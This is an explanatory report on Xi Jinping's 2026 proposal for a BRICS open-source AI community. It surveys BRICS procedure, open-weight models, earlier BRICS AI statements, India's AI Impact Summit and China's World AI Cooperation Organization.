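# Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS open-source AI community

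## What BRICS is and what open-source AI means

On 13 September 2026, the second day of the BRICS summit in New Delhi, the Chinese president Xi Jinping said China would lead in building an open-source artificial intelligence (AI) community for the BRICS countries. He also promised support for joint work on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and offered seminars and training courses. The plan takes up one sentence in the official transcript, Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026), and is the first of five initiatives on technology and trade.

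### Members, partners and procedure

BRICS is a group of emerging economies whose leaders meet once a year. It is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the last of which joined in 2011. In August 2023 the five invited six more countries. Argentina declined, while Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined at the start of 2024. Indonesia followed in January 2025. The group has 11 members, counting Saudi Arabia, the sixth country invited in 2023. The Indian news agency IANS, in *India plays key role as BRICS shapes an inclusive global order* (2026), put their combined share at 49.5% of the world's people, 40% of its output and 26% of its trade. The output figure is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes the group's share larger than it would be at market exchange rates.

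Saudi Arabia's membership is unsettled. IANS listed it as a member days before the summit, but a month earlier the Saudi newspaper Arab News left it out when naming the newer members in *India's BRICS presidency faces serious challenges* (2026). Observers often describe Saudi Arabia as still considering the invitation. Even BRICS Brasil, the official website from Brazil's year as chair, refers to "ten countries" in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS* and then lists eleven.

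BRICS also has partner countries, a status that its leaders created in October 2024. The *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) named ten: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners attend sessions of the summit and the foreign ministers' meetings, and they may endorse the final documents. *Life After Expansion* (2025), from the South African Institute of International Affairs, pointed out that they have no vote. The chair needs the members' consensus to invite them to other meetings.

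The BRICS chair passes to a different member every January. The chair organises and pays for the year's meetings, so it has a lot of influence over what the group discusses. Brazil held the chair in 2025 and India in 2026. China takes over in 2027 (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026, *Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times), and can then put its own AI plan on the agenda of every relevant meeting that year.

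Beijing cannot get the plan adopted alone, because BRICS takes all its decisions by consensus and any one member can block a joint text. In May 2026 the foreign ministers met in India and failed to agree on a joint statement because the war in Iran divided them. India instead issued a statement in its own name as chair, which the blog post *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reproduces. The September summit nearly ended without a joint statement too. According to *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026), in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, Iran and the United Arab Emirates held out over the wording on the conflict until the last hours, before all sides accepted a text on 12 September.

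### What a declaration commits anyone to

BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat. Brazil's officials have written that it is a forum for coordination, not an international organisation. Its leaders' declarations are not legally binding, because states take on legal duties by signing and ratifying agreements they mean to be binding, and no BRICS member has signed one that obliges it to carry out summit declarations. No court or office could enforce the declarations against a member.

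BRICS declarations express shared positions but do not bind members or create institutions. In El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders "reaffirm", "welcome", "commend" and "encourage". In Rio de Janeiro in 2025, they called for AI cooperation "in accordance with sovereign laws", so a government can follow its own rules without breaking a promise. Members can make binding commitments by treaty, as the original five did in 2014 to set up the New Development Bank, which has capital, staff and a headquarters in Shanghai.

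Declarations are still politically useful because they record what every member was willing to endorse, and officials build on them in later years. But practical work does not necessarily follow. The South African institute counted more than 180 BRICS mechanisms, including working groups, and found that many lacked a clear mandate or anyone to report to. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, many of the working groups under Brazil's chairmanship reportedly never met. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, seemed to have this record in mind when he told the other leaders in New Delhi that it was now their responsibility to "translate these resolutions into tangible results".

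A leader can announce an initiative in a speech without the other members' consent, so the announcement doesn't show that they agree. Xi's proposal commits China politically, if not legally, and the other ten governments can join, ignore or resist it. China could carry out much of the plan with its own money and companies. It could also sign up members one at a time, or try to include the community in a future joint text, which would require consensus.

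In July 2025, all the BRICS leaders backed the development of open-source AI in general terms in a joint statement, as Brazil's public news agency reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). The Chinese-led community, however, was Xi's offer alone. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) notes that the declaration the leaders adopted the day before his speech does not mention the community.

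### Models, weights and access

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to process and produce language and computer code. To train one, a developer splits the text into short pieces, called tokens, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct tokens more likely. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. A shorter round of training on sample answers and ratings then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

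A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The rest of the model is a fairly short program that combines the weights with the user's text. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model at a useful speed requires much more expensive equipment.

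The American company Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, which makes them closed models. Customers send text over the internet to a model running on servers the company controls, and the company returns an answer and charges by the amount of text. The company can log what customers ask, raise the price, retire a version they rely on, or stop serving them. OpenAI stopped serving developers in China in July 2024, when it began blocking them from its programming interface.

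The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. Whether users must rely on the developer depends on where the model runs, which they can't tell from the brand. Someone who chats with DeepSeek on the company's website sends text to DeepSeek's servers and depends on the company much as a customer of a closed model would. This changes only when the user, or a local firm the user trusts, runs a copy.

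A hospital or ministry with its own copy can use the model without any records leaving the building, and can keep the same version indefinitely. It can also adapt the model by training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as Brazilian court rulings or conversations in Amharic, which is called fine-tuning. This costs far less than training from scratch, partly because of low-rank adaptation, a method that Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The method leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, and the user has to train only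 those. But if a language hardly appeared in the original training text, such a light adjustment will not make the model fluent in it.

Releasing an open model is close to irreversible. The developer can delete the files from its own page, but not from the machines of people who have already downloaded them. It cannot see what they do with the model or fix their copies if someone finds a flaw. Users can also remove the safeguards, since a modest number of examples is enough to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can still sue over a breach of the licence, if a court will hear the case, and it can decline to publish its next model. A government that wants to limit foreign access to its country's open models therefore has to act before release, because later action can only affect future models.

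### Open-weight and open-source

People often call any downloadable AI model "open source", but the strict definition requires more. In software, the term refers to programs whose human-readable code anyone may use, study, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit that has maintained the software definition since 1998, published a version for AI in October 2024. It requires the same freedoms, and the developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

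DeepSeek-R1 does not meet that standard. DeepSeek published the weights under a permissive licence and described its methods in a paper, but it did not release the training data, so R1 is an open-weight model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases its OLMo models in full, including the training text. An engineer in Addis Ababa can change how R1 behaves but cannot check which texts it was trained on, or rebuild it without any that prove objectionable. The engineer could do both with OLMo, given enough computing power.

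The European Union's AI Act uses yet another standard. As Stan explains, it exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork if the weights and architecture are public and the licence lets people use and modify the model without payment. Providers can keep the training data private but must publish a summary of it. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A model can therefore qualify as open source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. Xi did not define "open source" in his speech, and Chinese officials, like much of the press, generally use the term for open-weight models.

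### What makes up an open-source community

An open-source AI community requires more than publishing a file. Existing communities usually have licences, shared data and tools, contributors, a place to host models, and some way of deciding who runs things.

The best-known host for open models in the West is Hugging Face, a company based in New York. Its closest Chinese counterpart is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022. On both sites, developers upload weights with a page describing the model, and others download the weights, test them and post modified versions. Much of the content overlaps because Chinese developers tend to publish on both sites, but users in mainland China lost direct access to Hugging Face in 2023.

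Each open model comes with a licence, and the terms vary. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. In 2025, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, required products using its Kimi K2 model to display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Meta required the largest companies to ask for permission before using its Llama models.

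Programmers rely heavily on shared tools and datasets. Hugging Face maintains a software library called Transformers that lets a programmer load thousands of different models with the same few lines of code, and ModelScope offers a toolkit for fine-tuning. Both also host datasets, which matter most for languages that the big developers neglect. Much of this material comes from university groups, companies and hobbyists who report faults, collect text in their own language or share adapted models. A government can pay for servers and courses on its own, but it can't order foreign programmers to take part, and they will go where the useful models and other programmers already are.

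Someone has to decide which changes to accept into a shared tool, which uploads to remove and who may hold an account. In some projects one company decides, while in others the founder gives up control to reassure other participants, as Meta did in 2022 when it moved PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, to a foundation with several companies on its board. The host's home country also matters. In 2019 GitHub, the American site where much of the world's open-source software is kept, restricted accounts in Iran to comply with US sanctions. It restored full service only in 2021, after the US government granted it a licence. A BRICS platform on Chinese servers would be beyond the reach of such an American order but subject to Chinese law.

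## AI cooperation in BRICS before the summit, 2023 to May 2026

By the time Xi spoke in New Delhi, BRICS had a leaders' statement on AI, an AI study group and a cooperation centre. All the members had agreed the statement's content. A year after Xi announced the study group, they were still discussing its terms of reference. The centre is a Chinese institution that other members may choose to join.

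### The study group of 2023

The study group belongs to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which links national research branches working on telecommunications and the internet. China opened its branch in Shenzhen in 2019. Xi told the Johannesburg summit on 23 August 2023 that BRICS countries had agreed to launch the group "at an early date", and he called for "AI governance frameworks and standards with broad-based consensus" (*Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). He raised both points under political and security cooperation, alongside the war in Ukraine, rather than under the economy.

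The joint text from that summit, the BRICS leaders' *Johannesburg II Declaration* (2023), does not mention the group or AI at all. Its 94 paragraphs cover topics as specific as nuclear medicine and the BRICS Games, but the closest it comes to AI is a passage welcoming a working group on the digital economy. AI was evidently not yet a priority for BRICS, though the omission does not necessarily mean anyone objected, since ministers often settle technical matters without their leaders.

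Thirteen months later, on 27 September 2024, the communications ministers met in Innopolis, Russia. In the *Declaration of the 10th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting* (2024), they recalled a decision to create four study groups, on AI, next-generation communications, the industrial internet and electromagnetic radiation. They noted "the discussion on their draft Terms of References", which would define each group's work, and encouraged the groups "to start work immediately". An earlier paragraph describes the AI group as "established", but it apparently had not begun work. The ministers also asked all members to nominate national branches of the parent institute, which suggests that some members had none.

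A month later, the leaders encouraged further consultation on AI through the institute in their Kazan declaration. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, described the group as doing joint research on algorithms, standards and uses of AI. The team favours this kind of cooperation but named no study or standard that had come out of it in a report of more than 50 pages, which suggests there were few to name.

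### China's centre in Shanghai

The China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center has an office, partners and some output. Jiang dates its official launch to 19 July 2024 and its inauguration in Shanghai to 3 January 2025. In his *Statement at the XVI BRICS Summit* (2024), delivered in Kazan on 23 October, Xi said China had "recently launched" the center. By then he was discussing AI under innovation rather than security, and he spoke of the "dividends of AI development". The January ceremony took place at a conference where Shanghai also presented its own plans for large models, according to *Shanghai unveils major AI initiatives, strengthens ties with BRICS* (2025) by the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (STCSM).

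Other members responded coolly to the centre. At Innopolis the ministers said only that they "note the initiative from China" and its invitation to interested parties. In diplomatic texts, to note something is to acknowledge it without approving of it. The same ministers used "welcome" for the results of a digital forum and "reiterate our support" for the Institute of Future Networks. China was not singled out, since they also only noted Russia's proposal for an alliance of private AI companies, which was likewise a national project with an open invitation.

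At the inauguration, the centre launched an Innovation Cooperation Platform to match companies with partners, transfer technology and train staff. An enterprise committee followed on 27 July 2025, during the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) described a guidance framework for AI enterprises as the "first key outcome". A vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said the framework would "better guide the global expansion of AI enterprises". So a year after its launch, the centre's first main product was advice for companies going abroad, presumably mostly Chinese ones, and it would be of little use to, for example, a health ministry in Addis Ababa.

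That September, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported that participants in a BRICS industrial forum had signed 14 projects and heard about progress on new centres, including one for AI (Zhu, 2025, *BRICS Forum in Xiamen Seals 14 Industry Deals*). The forum covered industry in general, including green technology, so the 14 deals are a poor measure of cooperation on AI.

Training is the part of China's effort that most resembles what Xi offered in 2026. In September 2024 a BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen ran a programme on AI technology and governance in three Chinese cities. China Daily's *AI offers fresh potential for group's cooperation* (2024) followed one participant, Dipuo Mazibuko, a department director in South Africa's communications ministry. Courses like this are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they bring foreign officials into contact with Chinese agencies and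 suppliers. In Kazan, Xi made a similar offer in digital education, with ten learning centres in BRICS countries over five years and training for 1,000 administrators, teachers and students, but he gave no figures for AI.

The centre's reported work up to September 2025 includes no shared model, dataset or code repository.

### What the leaders agreed in Rio

BRICS leaders issued their first separate document on AI on 6 July 2025, when Brazil held the chair. The *BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sets out guidelines for AI that explicitly exclude military uses. The leaders left each government to apply the guidelines through its own law or through international frameworks. Maiva D'Auria of BRICS Brasil reported that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed the statement.

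The leaders wrote that they "encourage open-source development", along with scientific and technological cooperation, "in line with national policies and priorities". Their reasons were that openness helps countries build their own capacity for research and deployment, and lets outsiders "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. They also encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning general models that others can adapt to their own purposes. Few ministries own machines that could run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, so efficiency and specialization matter to governments with little compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI.

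The leaders did not define "open", and a government could read the passage as covering only weights. Their passage on intellectual property suggests a stricter standard. In it, they asked for copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI, fair payment, and "transparency over AI model inputs and outputs". If inputs include training data, a company that publishes its weights but keeps its data private meets the first passage but not the second. Most Chinese and American open-weight models are released this way.

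The statement emphasises the United Nations more than open source. The leaders called the UN central to AI governance and wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". They backed two UN bodies that diplomats in New York were still negotiating: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and an independent scientific panel. They also recognised "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks. China could cite that clause a year later, when it and other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

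The leaders said that all countries, at any stage of development, have the right to develop and use AI. They wanted international cooperation to ease access to "AI technology and critical components" and to remove financial barriers to research. The components presumably include advanced chips, which the United States restricts companies from selling to China, Russia and Iran. The leaders also asked for multilingual training data, local AI talent and help from development banks in closing infrastructure gaps. They did not specify any funding or timetable, or assign the work to a BRICS body.

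A shorter passage deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The leaders warned that AGI controlled by a few actors could "create new forms of technological dependence". They probably had American companies in mind, but they named no one, and a member wary of relying on Chinese models could cite the same warning.

BRICS came away from Rio mainly with a shared negotiating position. Cardoso reported that the guidelines would shape the group's stance in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development. The foreign ministers used them that way in New York in September 2025, at a meeting chaired by India, the incoming BRICS chair. They called for AI governance under the UN and for AI "for good and for all", according to *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) from SAnews, South Africa's government news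 agency. The last phrase comes from the title of a 2024 Chinese capacity-building plan.

### India's AI Impact Summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, during its year as BRICS chair, but the summit was separate from BRICS. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Jiang reports that Indian officials counted more than 20 heads of state and 200,000 participants. India called it the first of these summits in the Global South, the political name for developing and emerging countries.

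In his address on 19 February, Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset to develop behind closed doors. He argued that AI would benefit the world only if people shared it and opened the code, because millions of young developers could then improve it and make it safer. He called for AI to be a global public good and for platforms to work as a "glass box", with safety rules that outsiders can check. India had thus made the public case for open AI, without China in the lead, seven months before Xi's speech in the same city.

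At the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Indian firms signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which would help governments track its effects on jobs, and to test their models better in neglected languages, including India's 22 officially recognised ones. The commitments did not require them to release any model weights. India called for open code at the same summit, but it needed the leading sellers of closed models as well as open-source developers.

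The governments' own text, the AI Impact declaration, drew 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations at first and 91 later. Both the United States and China endorsed it. That was an achievement for India, since the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit a year before. The text has seven pillars:

- wider access to AI resources, such as compute, data and models, which India calls "democratising" them
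- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- access for social empowerment, meaning AI that reaches people whom technology usually passes by
- human capital, or skills and retraining
- resilient, innovative and efficient AI systems, including lower energy use

Several pillars came with a voluntary product. India offered a charter on spreading AI resources for the first pillar and a shared collection of AI applications that other countries could copy for the second. The trust pillar had a repository of tools and benchmarks, and the science pillar had a network of research institutions. The endorsers acknowledged that open-source applications can help AI spread across sectors "where appropriate". This wording is weaker than the Rio statement and what Modi had argued for, but it also had to be acceptable to Washington. The declaration does not oblige any government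 to fund or publish anything, which helps explain how two rivals could endorse it.

In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, promoted the American AI Exports Program, under which US companies sell foreign buyers a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. He announced that companies from partner countries could supply parts of these packages, and that a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, would send people with technical skills to help put AI into public services. He also described financing for countries that could not afford to buy. In the same speech he rejected global governance of AI outright, contrary to the position BRICS had taken in Rio. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI, at the summit.

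The American package requires less work from a buyer with few engineers than an open model does, because the suppliers install and maintain most of it. But the buyer depends on those suppliers as much as customers of a closed model depend on theirs.

### India's own open-source work

India had practical as well as diplomatic reasons to favour open code. Its government adopted a policy of preferring open-source software in 2015, and much of its public digital infrastructure, including its identity and payment systems, runs on open standards. In AI, India had a pressing need for better support for languages that the big developers served badly.

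BHASHINI, the Indian government's language programme, started in 2022. It offers speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis through a common interface that public services can use. By 2025 it had more than 350 models, many of them from Indian universities. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras released IndicTrans2, an open model that translates between English and all 22 official languages. For example, a farmer can ask a question aloud in Odia, and software converts the speech to text, translates it, finds an answer and reads the answer back. Each step needs a model that works in Odia, and an error in the first step carries through to the later ones.

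Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, is an example of India's move from adapting foreign models to training its own. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a French open-weight model that it had trained further on Indian languages. At the February summit it presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, and in March it released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The government had given the company access to 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips. Sarvam's larger model is less than a sixth the size of DeepSeek-R1, which makes it easier to run, though size alone is a poor measure of quality.

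In a survey of Indian startups, 76% were building on open-source technologies. The figure doesn't distinguish Indian models from American or Chinese ones, and it measures use, not code contributions. Still, a proposal for an open-source community would find a large audience in India. The country already has its own platforms, including AIKosh, a government site that opened in March 2025 and hosts datasets and models for Indian developers, much as ModelScope does for Chinese ones.

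Compute was the harder problem. Jiang puts the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, at about $1.25 billion. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the summit that India would add 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, to the 38,000 it had. Startups, researchers and students would be able to use them cheaply. Private firms own and run the machines, while the government pays part of the cost and decides who gets to use them. Vaishnaw argued that suitably sized models could handle the vast majority of uses, so India did not need to build a very large one. That strategy suits the use of open models from abroad, but the chips come mostly from Nvidia, and it would be risky for India to antagonise the United States, which licenses their export.

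### What the members wanted, and what stood in the way

A report by Jiang's team at Fudan described the other members' calculations in some detail, and is useful evidence of how Chinese specialists saw the group at the time. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance released it at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, two months before Xi's proposal. Jiang had also published a policy brief in May, *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), through a university centre in Rio.

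By their account, Brazil wants to speak for the Global South and uses AI cooperation to secure that role. India wants foreign technology and a stronger industry at home, and is wary of dominant powers "from either East or West". Russia hopes to write rules and to get around Western restrictions by sharing chips and data with other members. South Africa presents itself as Africa's voice, while Indonesia and Ethiopia offer links to their regions. Any of them can support open-source AI in a general statement, but they would have trouble agreeing on who should run a common platform, because at least three of them want to lead.

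BRICS members differ even more in capacity than in ambition. About 55% of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, and roughly a quarter use the internet, compared with nearly everyone in the United Arab Emirates. China accounted for 61.1% of the world's AI patents in 2022, and the United States for 20.9%. Patent counts are a rough guide because companies file many unimportant patents. But no other BRICS member comes close to China on any similar measure, so most of the models these countries exchanged would be Chinese.

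The Fudan team grouped BRICS members by how they deal with Western technology. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depend on it heavily and try to limit the risk. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt look for additional suppliers. Sanctions have forced Russia and Iran to build substitutes at home. Jiang concludes that these differences hinder joint purchases and shared computing. For example, a Russian developer may have to use a Chinese or domestic model, while a developer in Abu Dhabi can buy from almost anyone if the US government does not object.

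Chinese suppliers have already lost business because of that condition. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and the American government required G42 to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. "You cannot be both in China's camp and our camp," the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of emerging technology. Using Chinese hardware is a more visible commitment than downloading a Chinese model, and G42 could run such a model on American chips without violating the requirement. But an Emirati official deciding whether to join a Chinese-led AI community would remember what the Americans had required of G42.

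Data laws are another obstacle. Russia requires companies to collect and store Russians' personal data in Russia and to get approval before sending it abroad. Brazil allows transfers under strict conditions, India has its own rules, and BRICS has no common arrangement for moving data across borders. Members can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing model weights, which are not normally subject to data-transfer rules, but they would still face it when sharing the medical records or court files that would make a model useful in each country.

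The report has a section on dependence on Western technology but none on dependence on Chinese technology, even though its remark about India's wariness towards the East directly raises that issue. Jiang's team also judged India's summit severely, seeing "insurmountable structural contradictions" in its ambitions and warning that its diplomacy could end in "empty talk". They did not judge China's own BRICS centre by the same standard, and its record up to then would not have done well.

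The specialists made many recommendations, including a committee for strategic dialogue, computing centres on several continents, joint investment funds and an AI scholarship. They also wanted BRICS to train officials on the model of China's existing seminars, which is close to what Xi later offered. They mentioned open source only as one item in a list of areas for joint research. They did not mention any plan by Beijing for a BRICS open-source community, though one may already have existed in July.

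### The foreign ministers' wording of May 2026

The last BRICS text on AI before the summit was the chair's statement from the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026. A chair's statement carries less weight than a joint one, but members recorded reservations only on two paragraphs, about Gaza and the Red Sea, and not on the AI passage in paragraph 49.

That paragraph of the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* lists aims for international cooperation, most of which closely follow the pillars of India's AI Impact declaration.

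| Subject | Wording in May 2026 | Nearest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Development | "immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all" | Rio statement: "milestone opportunity to boost development" |
| Access | "enhancing accessibility of AI resources", with safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability | India's pillar on AI resources |
| Energy | "promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" | India's pillar on efficient systems |
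| Science | "fostering AI Science and Innovation" | India's pillar on science |
| Trust | "developing trustworthy AI technologies" | India's pillar on secure and trusted AI |
| Economy | "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" | India's pillar of nearly the same name |

The ministers added "mitigating potential risks" and called the whole list essential for a fair future for all countries, "especially those of Global South". In a separate paragraph on work, they mentioned new jobs but also "job displacement and inequality".

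The ministers also "congratulated India on the successful holding of the AI Impact Summit" and "acknowledged" the World AI Conference in Shanghai and its contribution to cooperation "for good and for all". The text kept China's phrase but was warmer about India's event, as one would expect when India led the drafting.

The ministers did not mention open source anywhere in the document. In paragraph 49 they also left out the UN's role in AI, the Institute of Future Networks and China's centre in Shanghai. They ended the paragraph by committing to "implement the BRICS Leaders' Statement" from Rio, and so kept that statement's encouragement of open-source development.

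## China's campaign on AI governance, 2023 to July 2026

China launched WAICO at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, two months after the BRICS foreign ministers acknowledged the conference. Xi gave the opening speech in person for the first time. Other BRICS governments had already heard much of what he would propose in New Delhi, because China had made similar offers since 2023 to the UN, regional groups and the countries in its own lending programme.

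### From principles to an organisation

Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum of countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. In the text, China argued that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and that people must always keep control of it. China also objected to countries using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold others back. The initiative gave China its own position to set against the restrictions on advanced chip sales to China that the United States had tightened the day before, and against the first AI summit, due at Bletchley Park two weeks later.

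It already called for AI technology to be made available on open-source terms. Two other principles prepared the way for WAICO, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from a European project that follows standard-setting in China. They were respect for each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the idea that AI should be a global public good, meaning a benefit that all countries can share.

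Chinese diplomats took these ideas to the UN in 2024. On 1 July the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's non-binding resolution on AI capacity building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, whose own resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had passed in March with China's support. In September China published the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which covers infrastructure, training, data and safety. In December it set up an informal group of supportive states at the UN, with Zambia as co-chair. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, welcomed all three steps in September 2025 (GMT8 Press, 2025).

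The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation body at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Its headquarters were provisionally planned for Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025), which also reported the proposal. Li warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan to export complete packages of American AI to its allies. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) later described Li's proposal as a response to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide.

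At first, Beijing put more emphasis on rules. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said in 2025 that the new World AI Cooperation Organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That November, Xi (2025), in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, told Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that the organization would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. He also asked for closer cooperation on open-source technologies. By 17 June 2026, officials had announced at a press conference that China was stepping up its preparations for the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for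 World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

### What the WAICO agreement sets up

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signing for China. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN agency.

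Three days later Xinhua set out what WAICO would work on:

- AI capacity in developing countries, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research
- practical cooperation, with a platform that matches countries' needs to suppliers, projects that bring AI into existing industries, and open-source ecosystems that members build together
- support for the UN's role in AI, including the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024

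The guidelines that Ma had put first in 2025 were no longer at the top. Xinhua added that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary" restrictions on its AI development. These assurances probably made signing easier for governments that also buy American technology. In 2024, by contrast, Raimondo had presented the Emiratis with a choice between camps.

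WAICO may still have some influence over rules. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open source. A common standard keeps buyers from being tied to one supplier, but it also favours companies whose products already meet it, and among WAICO's members those companies would mostly be Chinese.

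WAICO's two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. It can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so a government unwilling to sign could still attend. SESEC noted in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

The agreement covers decision-making procedures, but neither Xinhua nor SESEC said whether the Council votes or needs consensus, and neither mentioned a budget or members' contributions. China will presumably bear much of the early cost as host, and an organisation that depends on one government for its money tends to defer to it. The decision rule matters particularly to small members, because they could block a Chinese proposal only under consensus.

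The signatories still have to ratify the agreement, often with their parliaments' approval. Brazil's government, for example, needs the consent of its Congress. Chinese officials nevertheless call all the signatories "founding members". A treaty of this kind usually takes effect after a minimum number of ratifications, but Xinhua and SESEC did not give one.

On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published the same day. China was the first founding member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). According to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had taken the lead as initiator and host and would now work to get the organisation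 running. WAICO was apparently not yet operating, almost four months after Xi had announced that it had come into being.

### Which BRICS members signed

Six BRICS members signed on 16 July: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia. Iran's ambassador signed in China on 31 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records seven other late signatures, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not on SESEC's list of signatories in early August.

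By Guo's count, the total had risen to 38 by November. Only one country had been added, so at least three of those four BRICS members had still not joined. In a September speech in New Delhi, Xi had invited BRICS countries to join.

India's absence matters most for BRICS, which could not endorse WAICO or adopt its work without India's agreement. India had joined the American-led Pax Silica in February, though nothing in Xinhua's account of WAICO would prevent a country from belonging to both. India also wanted to lead the Global South on AI itself, which would be awkward to do through an organisation based in Shanghai and sponsored by China.

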